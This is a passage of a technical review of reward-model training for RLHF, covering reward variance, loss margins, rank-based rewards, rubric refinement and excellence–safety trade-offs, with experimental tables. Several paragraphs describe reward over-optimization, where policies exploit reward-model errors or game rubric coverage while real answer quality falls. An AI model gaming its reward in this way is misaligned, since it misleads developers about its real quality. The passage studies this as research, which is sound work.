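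Their measure is reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two independently sampled responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least a constant divided by the cube root of the initial reward variance. This holds for both the reward model's scores and the true reward they stand in for. If every gap shrinks to a tenth, the variance falls to a hundredth and the minimum time rises by a factor of 4.6.

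Accuracy doesn't appear in that bound. For a simplified policy, in which every response has its own adjustable parameter, they prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model gives one excellent response a high score, so the policy quickly learns to write that response, even though the model ranks nearly every other pair incorrectly.

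The theorem gives only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It doesn't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which enlarges updates when the variance is low.

### Experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models with the plain loss, each on a different mixture of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also made a version of ArmoRM with narrower score gaps that kept every pair in the right order.

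They rescaled all the scores to the same overall spread, then trained policies with RLOO. This algorithm subtracts the average score of the other responses to the same prompt from each score, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
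| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, narrow version | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The narrow version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, a trained reward model could even beat ArmoRM. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the trained models and could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

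After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The correlation with variance was only 0.26 to 0.41 in four variations of the experiment, which used a smaller policy, different initial training, another true reward or another way of rescaling. Each experiment had so few reward models that correlations this small could easily be due to chance.

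The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the gaps. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so either could explain why some models trained the policy better. The narrow version avoids this problem, but Razin and colleagues made it by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which left those prompts with almost no influence. The slow training may therefore reflect learning from half the prompts rather than the effect of moderately narrow gaps on all of them. They report similar trends with other percentages and factors. GRPO would largely restore the signal on the affected prompts.

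A further experiment used four public reward models and six policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy but the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses. All six policies raised RM-Gemma-2B's scores more than those of any other reward model, but training on it never produced the largest gain in true reward, and for four policies it produced the smallest. When a reward model ranks responses in the wrong order, high variance makes the policy learn the wrong behavior faster.

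They repeated part of this experiment with GRPO. For a Pythia policy with 1 billion parameters, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest gain in true reward, 0.131, compared with 0.067 to 0.101 for the others. With RLOO, the same reward model also came first, but by only 0.003. For a fine-tuned Llama policy, all four gains were between 0.27 and 0.29, and the differences were within the variation between runs. These results fit the expectation that GRPO makes variance less important, although the reward models also differ in accuracy.

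### Would a margin raise the variance?

Razin and colleagues suggest using larger margins in reward-model training to raise variance, but they didn't test this. They tried multiplying all the rewards by a constant, which left the trends unchanged. Their explanation is that when variance is low, noise can dominate the estimated gradient, and multiplication amplifies the noise as well.

In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) use the same theory to justify widening gaps in DPO. If a policy wrote only the two responses in a preference pair, each half the time, the reward variance would be a quarter of the squared score gap. Doubling the gap from 2 to 4 would therefore raise the variance from 1 to 4. For this reason, they add a term to the DPO loss that encourages wider gaps, especially for pairs whose gap is below the median.

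This, together with filtering out noisy pairs and mixing wide and narrow gaps in each batch, raised win rates by an average of 5.2 points, or 3.4 points when adjusted for length. But DPO has no separate reward model, so the result doesn't show that a policy would learn faster from a reward model trained with a margin.

Widening the score gap between two responses in the preference data also may not separate two new responses, and a policy generates many responses that are not in that data. In the table above, training the reward model on the policy's own responses instead of UltraFeedback's raised the reward variance from 0.31 to 0.63, with the plain loss and no margin.

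### Comparisons have to reach the responses being scored

Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D. A reward model scores A and C at 5 and B and D at 0. Adding 20 to the scores of C and D changes neither gap, so we can't tell from the training data whether A is better than C. A margin doesn't help, because it acts only on the gap within each compared pair. In a neural network, shared weights connect the pairs' scores to some extent, but the connection may be weak.

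Pukdee and colleagues call the strength of this link connectivity. For each pair of scoring functions the model could learn, they divide the difference between the functions on the gaps in the training comparisons by their difference on the test responses. Connectivity is the lowest of these ratios. In the example, it is zero because two functions can match on every training gap and still differ on A and C.

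Their accuracy bound combines connectivity with the size of the true gaps. The reward model orders a pair correctly whenever the error in its estimated gap is smaller than the true gap. Wider true gaps leave room for larger errors, and high connectivity keeps the errors small. In simulations, connectivity fell when the rejected responses chosen were extremely easy or extremely hard to tell from good ones. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

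They also trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, using fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B. The datasets included SHP, which contains preferences from Reddit, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. They tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, labeled by a Skywork reward model.

| Training data | Learned score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
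|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Training on SHP produced the narrowest score gaps, but accuracy was about 4 points higher than with HH or PKU-SafeRLHF, so wide gaps alone don't make a reward model accurate on new responses. The evidence that connectivity explains accuracy is weaker, since HH has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but isn't more accurate. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's first place to its wider gaps, but its training and test pairs come from the same dataset, which alone could explain the result.

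### Rewards built from rankings

Whereas a margin widens score gaps, RRC discards the size of the reward model's scores. A generative reward model compares responses two at a time, and each response earns a reward proportional to its number of wins. One version compares the policy's eight responses to a prompt with one another, and the other compares each of them with eight fixed "anchor" responses written by a reference model.

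The reward that the method replaces is the probability that the generative model gives to the verdict "this response is better". Such probabilities saturate near 0 and 1. In a related model that judged single responses, 42% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46% were above 0.9, so most good responses got nearly the same reward.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B policies using GRPO and reward models of the same size. The scores below are percentages, except for WildBench, which uses a scale of 0 to 100.

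| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins against one another | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |

Repeating each anchor comparison eight times and taking the majority verdict raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 41.3%. More computation doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because with smaller reward models and an equal number of queries, wins within the group reached 36.4% and wins against anchors reached 35.8%, compared with 32.8% for the best version of the probability reward.

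The gains show that a policy can learn well from rewards that ignore the reward model's score gaps, but not that the gaps are useless. The probability reward was nearly binary, whereas win counts have several levels, so RRC also gave GRPO a more finely graded signal. The generative models had also learned from written explanations that the scalar model never saw, which complicates the comparison between them. A cleaner test would train one policy on the scalar model's scores and another on those scores converted to ranks, but the paper doesn't include one.

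Ranking also discards how far apart the responses are. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 10. If each is compared with the other three, they win 0, 1, 2 and 3 times, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. True scores would give −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70. Ranking therefore gives the outstanding response less credit and encourages the mediocre response of quality 3. Anchors can preserve some of the distance, because several of them may fall between the mediocre response and the outstanding one. But the reward still saturates abruptly once the policy beats every anchor every time. All its responses then get the same reward, and learning stops.

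### Where a margin could help

A margin that doesn't change how responses are ranked can't improve best-of-N sampling, rewards built from rankings, or GRPO with two responses per prompt. With larger groups, GRPO could benefit from a margin that varies with preference strength, since that changes the relative sizes of the score gaps. A fixed margin has less potential benefit, because GRPO's per-group normalization cancels any uniform stretching of the gaps. In penalized training without that normalization, a developer can get the same effect as uniform stretching by lowering the penalty weight λ.

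Chittepu and colleagues' DPO results point the same way, since margins from true score differences produced better policies than a fixed margin did.

A margin could also help by widening real differences relative to the reward model's errors. Suppose two of the policy's responses truly differ by 0.2, and the error in their estimated gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward model then ranks them correctly 66% of the time. If a margin widened the real difference to 1 without changing the error, accuracy would rise to 98%, but if it multiplied both by five, accuracy would stay at 66%. Before training a policy, a developer can tell which case applies by having people compare some of the policy's responses and checking whether the margin makes the reward model more accurate on them.

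## Do margins raise excellence at the cost of other qualities?

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would train the same reward model on the same pairs with and without a margin or margin bonus, then measure how well each version recognizes outstanding responses, correct ones and safe ones. In the indirect evidence available, NVIDIA's margin loss shifted scores between RewardBench categories, but most of the shift disappeared with a different starting model. PaTaRM tested its graded reward for stability rather than excellence.

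*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) reports the closest experiment. It trains a model to write rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, for judging whether a text suits a particular user. The last training stage is reinforcement learning with a margin-based reward. On an Amazon review task, this stage increased the average lead of users' genuine reviews over strong alternatives from 0.001 to 0.026. The genuine reviews' own score stayed at 0.931, so the lead presumably grew because the alternatives scored lower. But the comparison removes the whole reinforcement learning stage, not just the margin, and it doesn't measure excellence.

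### An invented example with two qualities

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of a response's excellence and safety, with both weights learned in training. In type A pairs, the chosen response is 2 points more excellent and equally safe. In type B pairs, the chosen response is 0.5 points safer and equally excellent. *ENCORE* (2025), a paper on safety reward models that combine scores for several rules, derives the gradient for each weight. For a single pair, the size of that gradient is the push on the score gap multiplied by the difference in that quality between the two responses.

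If both weights have reached 2, type A pairs have a gap of 4 and type B pairs have a gap of 1. The table compares the plain loss to one with a margin of 3 for type A and 1 for type B.

| Quality | Score gap | Gradient, plain loss | Gradient, with margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellence (type A) | 4 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Safety (type B) | 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

At the start of training, when both weights are zero, excellence makes up 80% of the gradient under the plain loss. When both weights reach 2, its share has fallen to 21%, because the type A pairs have saturated and most of the gradient now comes from safety. Adding the margins raises the share for excellence back up to 68%, which reverses most of the shift toward safety.

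Both gradients are larger with the margins, so neither quality gets worse by itself. The drawback appears when one response is more excellent and the other is safer, because the ratio of the weights then decides which response wins. The next table shows the weights after 20 units of idealized training, with both starting at zero. The last column shows how many points of excellence offset the loss of one point of safety.

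| Margins for types A and B | Excellence weight | Safety weight | Excellence needed per point of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.17 | 3.01 | 1.39 |
| 3 and 1 | 3.64 | 4.33 | 1.19 |
| 3 and 1.5 | 3.64 | 5.00 | 1.37 |
| 3 and 3 | 3.64 | 6.92 | 1.90 |

For example, a response that is one point more excellent than its rival but 0.8 points less safe scores 0.24 below the rival without margins and 0.18 above it with margins of 3 and 1.

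Which quality gains at the other's expense depends on how the developer sets the margins. A margin of 3 on every pair makes the model stricter about safety than it was without margins, because the margin can widen the narrow gaps in type B pairs more. Margins of 3 and 1.5 almost restore the original balance.

Margins conflict with safety more directly if the excellent responses tend to be less safe. Suppose the chosen response in each type A pair is also 0.2 points less safe. Type A pairs then push the safety weight down. Under the plain loss, they hardly do so once they have saturated, and the net gradient for safety is still 0.13. If only the type A pairs have a margin of 3, they keep pushing the weight down, and the net gradient falls to 0.06.

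This example shows that margins can raise excellence and lower other qualities. Whether they do depends on which pairs have large margins and on whether the qualities conflict in the data. We can't use the sizes in the example to predict what happens in real training, because a real reward model has no separate weight for each quality.

### Why errors among the best responses matter most

Losing some accuracy on other distinctions might be worthwhile if recognizing excellence matters more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that it does when developers use the reward model for reinforcement learning. When training penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point, the highest-scoring responses gain by far the most probability, so an error in their order has a large effect on what the policy produces. Errors among the worst responses matter little because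 the policy soon stops producing them.

They rank the starting model's responses by true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, then compare reward models that use the same set of scores but assign them to different responses. All these reward models move the policy equally far from the starting model, so any difference in true quality comes from errors in how they rank the responses. With λ = 0.2, the probability of a response with a score of 1 is multiplied by a factor 148 times as large as that for a response with a score of 0.

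Their formula gives the following win rates against the starting model when the reward model ranks everything correctly, reverses the order of the worst half, or reverses the order of the best half.

| Penalty λ | All correct | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 55% |

A lower penalty lets the policy move further. If the reward model ranks the worst half of responses in reverse order, the error makes almost no difference in the end. If it reverses the best half, the win rate rises and then falls back toward 50% even though the reward model's scores keep rising, a pattern called reward over-optimization. Zhang and colleagues also find that a reward model can misrank most responses and still guide a policy well. Ranking the top 10% correctly brings the win rate close to the best possible once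 the policy has moved a moderate distance, and ranking the top 40% correctly gives nearly optimal results at every distance.

The argument is convincing about the order of responses, but it gives little support for margins. All the reward models in the comparison use the same set of scores, so the theorem does not cover a margin that widens gaps without reordering any responses.

Margins based on preference strength may even emphasize the wrong pairs. Llama 2's largest margins went to pairs rated "significantly better", a rating more likely when a good response beats a poor one than when an excellent response beats a great one. If an excellent and a great response have scores 0.2 apart, the plain loss still gives the pair a push of 0.45, close to its value for a tie, so saturation isn't what limits that comparison. Keeping up the push on clear pairs reduces this pair's share of the update.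 APLOT's margins, which are larger for similar responses, fit the argument better, but they also push apart similar poor responses.

### Rubrics that separate great responses

*Chasing the Tail* proposes improving the grading criteria rather than the loss. Each prompt has its own rubric of yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. For a prompt describing a patient's symptoms, one criterion might be that the response names the right diagnosis. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is their combined weight divided by the total weight of the rubric.

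Two strong responses often meet the same criteria and get the same score. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues show both to GPT-4.1 along with the current rubric and ask it to turn the differences into new or sharper criteria. In one medical case, two tied responses got different scores after GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The full method repeats this process, scoring a pool of responses with the current rubric, refining the rubric using the top two, and scoring the pool again.

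They trained policies from Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using 5,000 prompts from each of two general collections and a medical one, and 1,147 finance prompts. To refine the rubrics, they used "good" responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A more diverse pool had 16 responses per prompt from several leading models. The table gives win rates (%) against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model of the same size, and scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts.

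| Rubric | General prompts | Medical prompts | Finance prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 0.300 |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 0.291 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 0.316 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 0.335 |
| Four great pairs, diverse pool | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 0.351 |

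The overall gains are too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. On 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a difference is about 2 points, and refinement added 8.4 points on the general prompts and 12.7 on the medical ones. The advantage of one great pair over one good pair is less certain, since it was about 3 to 4 points in three of the four test sets but only 0.3 on the other general collection. Ordinary fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses reached 35.9% on the general prompts, so a simpler method could have produced some of the gain from the rubrics.

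Refinement also delayed over-optimization. In longer runs on medicine and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Those trained on rubrics from several diverse great pairs kept their gains much longer.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that differences between two judges' preferences wouldn't confuse the results. The win rates therefore measure how well the policy learned what GPT-4.1 prefers. HealthBench is a more independent check, and scores on it also improved.

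### Did accuracy elsewhere fall?

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses from the stronger model, Qwen3-8B, and on pairs from the weaker base model. These two agreement rates are the closest the study comes to separate scores for excellence and ordinary quality.

| Rubric | Stronger responses | Weaker responses |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
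| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great pairs, diverse pool | 47.9% | 69.8% |

With four great pairs, accuracy was higher on both the stronger and the weaker responses than with one good pair. One great pair did better than one good pair on the stronger responses and 1.2 points worse on the weaker ones, which would fit a small trade-off, but that loss is within the noise. Ties counted as wrong, so accuracies below 50% don't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing, and some of the improvement may come from having fewer ties. A new criterion that broke ties at random would get half of them right, so breaking ties in 18% of pairs this way would account for the entire rise from 40.3% to 49.2%. But the policies also improved, so the criteria were probably more informative than that.

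A margin redistributes effort among a fixed set of pairs. A rubric can gain criteria without losing any, but the new criteria dilute the old ones. In a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, a safety criterion is worth 10% of the reward, and adding two more criteria reduces that to 8.3%. The study's main results are win rates and benchmark totals, which could hide such a loss. The content of the new criteria gives no clear sign of one. Comparing great responses was more likely than comparing good ones to produce criteria about risk and safety (55% to 45%), but good responses produced 67% of the refinements that corrected errors.

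Zhang and colleagues also tried training a Bradley-Terry reward model on responses from stronger models. Adding 5,000 of these responses to 5,000 of the policy's own did not improve the reward model. They suspect that the reward model learns superficial features of the stronger models' writing. If so, a margin on these pairs would make the reward model rely more on those features.

### Signs of a trade when training policies

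*MR-FlowDPO* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a music generator. Training on pairs with larger reward differences improved the music's aesthetics but reduced the gains in rhythmic stability. However, the researchers changed which pairs the generator learned from, not the margin in a reward model's loss.

Selecting pairs by their reward difference also changes the size and makeup of the training set. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required gap from 1 to 5 cut the training set from 148,764 pairs to 1,815. The share of pairs in which a stronger "teacher" model wrote the winning response rose from about 30% to between 35% and 38%, and the trained models' responses became shorter. Any of these changes could shift the balance between qualities. Results can also vary when the required gap is the same, as in two implementations with length-adjusted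 win rates of 43.9% and 37.7%.

*Focal Reward* (2026) takes the opposite approach to a margin. As training proceeds, it shifts weight from the rubric criteria a policy already satisfies to those with more room for improvement. In one example, the usual reward favored a flawed response that ignored the role-play format the user wanted, while the reweighted reward favored one that followed it. The method consistently outperformed a baseline with fixed weights across a wide range of settings. This suggests that once a criterion is saturated, training effort can be more useful on other criteria, which is an argument against using a margin to keep that effort on the saturated one. But the judge and the rubric stay the same throughout, so the evidence is about training a policy, not a reward model.

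A similar method, POW3R from Scale Labs, moves training pressure away from criteria that the policy already meets or can't yet reach. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that POW3R did worse than leaving the rubric alone on prompts unlike the training data, at every checkpoint where both could be compared. Its score of 27.0% was the lowest of any run.

*Rubric Dropout* instead leaves out some of the criteria during training. The best checkpoint trained on the full rubric scored 31.2%, and the best checkpoints with dropout scored about the same, but dropping up to half the criteria helped the policy keep its gains as training continued. Dropping half raised the average late in training by 2.0 points, while dropping 60% lowered it by 0.5. The paper concludes that spreading training pressure over many criteria makes a policy more robust and that concentrating it does harm. On that view, a large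 margin for excellence is risky because it concentrates the pressure. *Focal Reward* and *Rubric Dropout* may not conflict, since moving weight to a neglected criterion can either spread the pressure or concentrate it.

Qualities can also trade off without a margin. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics covered more of the listed points but did worse on physicians' criteria. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, coverage rose by 5.5 points and the score on physicians' criteria fell by 28.1. With Doubao-lite, coverage rose by 17.7 points and that score fell by 8.2. An experiment on margins would therefore need a baseline without a margin and more than one judge. Otherwise, researchers could attribute to the margin a trade-off that ordinary training produces, or badly misjudge the size of the trade-off.

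Restoring a lost signal doesn't always make other qualities worse, though. *ConRub-Med* (2026) trained a medical policy with GRPO and found that the share of groups in which all the responses got the same reward rose from 2.8% in the first epoch to 7.7% in the third. By then, 85% of those ties were at the maximum reward. The researchers had a judge compare responses within the tied groups and turned its preferences into a training signal. The average on tests of general ability rose from 63.0 to 74.3, while the medical average barely changed, from 51.5 to 51.8. The judge provided a signal in only 90 of 847 tied groups, so an 11-point gain is surprisingly large and needs to be replicated. As in *Chasing the Tail*, the signal came from new judgments, whereas a margin would only have given the existing labels more weight.

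### Ways to avoid the trade

In the two-quality example, raising the safety margin from 1 to 1.5 almost removed the shift toward excellence. Doing the same in practice is harder because a preference label doesn't record which quality decided the comparison. A developer would have to sort the pairs by deciding quality, or try several margins and measure each quality separately on held-out pairs.

Changing the data is another way to widen gaps selectively. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, the gap between two responses depends on how many of the model's responses fall between them in quality. A larger N widens every gap, whereas adding responses of intermediate quality widens particular ones. With N = 9, an acceptable response at the 60th percentile scores 3.2 points above a harmful one at the 40th. Adding enough intermediate responses to move the two responses to the 70th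 and 30th percentiles increases the gap to 6.8. The paper suggests widening the gap between harmful and acceptable outputs for safety, and between correct solutions and near-misses for reasoning. This part of the paper is theoretical, and a wider gap for safety could still change the balance between safety and excellence.

A developer can also train a separate score for each quality. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* trains one model to give an overall score, using the plain loss, and separate scores for several qualities, using numerical ratings. The separate scores made the overall score harder to exploit on unfamiliar data, and the plain loss made the separate scores more accurate. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline. Training on several qualities at once therefore doesn't have to make any of them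 worse.

*RubricRM* (2026) applies a similar idea to a generative reward model for images, rewarding it separately for an accurate score gap on each quality. Getting the direction of the gap right matters most. If the model exaggerates how much better one image looks, it loses reward for that quality only.

Separate scores don't remove the trade-off completely, because reinforcement learning still needs a single reward. Suppose meeting an excellence criterion adds 5 points to that reward, while correctness and safety add 2 each. A response that is only excellent gets 5, and a response that is correct and safe gets 4. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) studies this effect in a reward model based on Mistral-7B, using pairs in which one response meets more criteria and should therefore rank higher. The model ranked 99.0% of the pairs correctly when the unequal gains favored that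 response, and 86.4% when they favored the other one. Widening the gap on excellence alone could therefore raise or lower ranking accuracy, depending on whether the responses that meet more criteria also tend to be the excellent ones.

The rule for combining the scores can make a large difference. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 29.5 ± 1.1 over three runs when the criteria were added up in the usual way, and 45.8 ± 1.8 with the paper's own method. Just grouping the original criteria recovered 11.4 points of that 16.3-point difference. A judge that weighed all the criteria together and gave one overall score did at least as well as the paper's method, at 47.6 ± 1.0. If a margin for excellence did harm safety, a developer with separate scores could see the loss and change how much safety counts, or reject any response below a minimum safety score.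 With a single score, the loss could go unnoticed until someone tested the policy.
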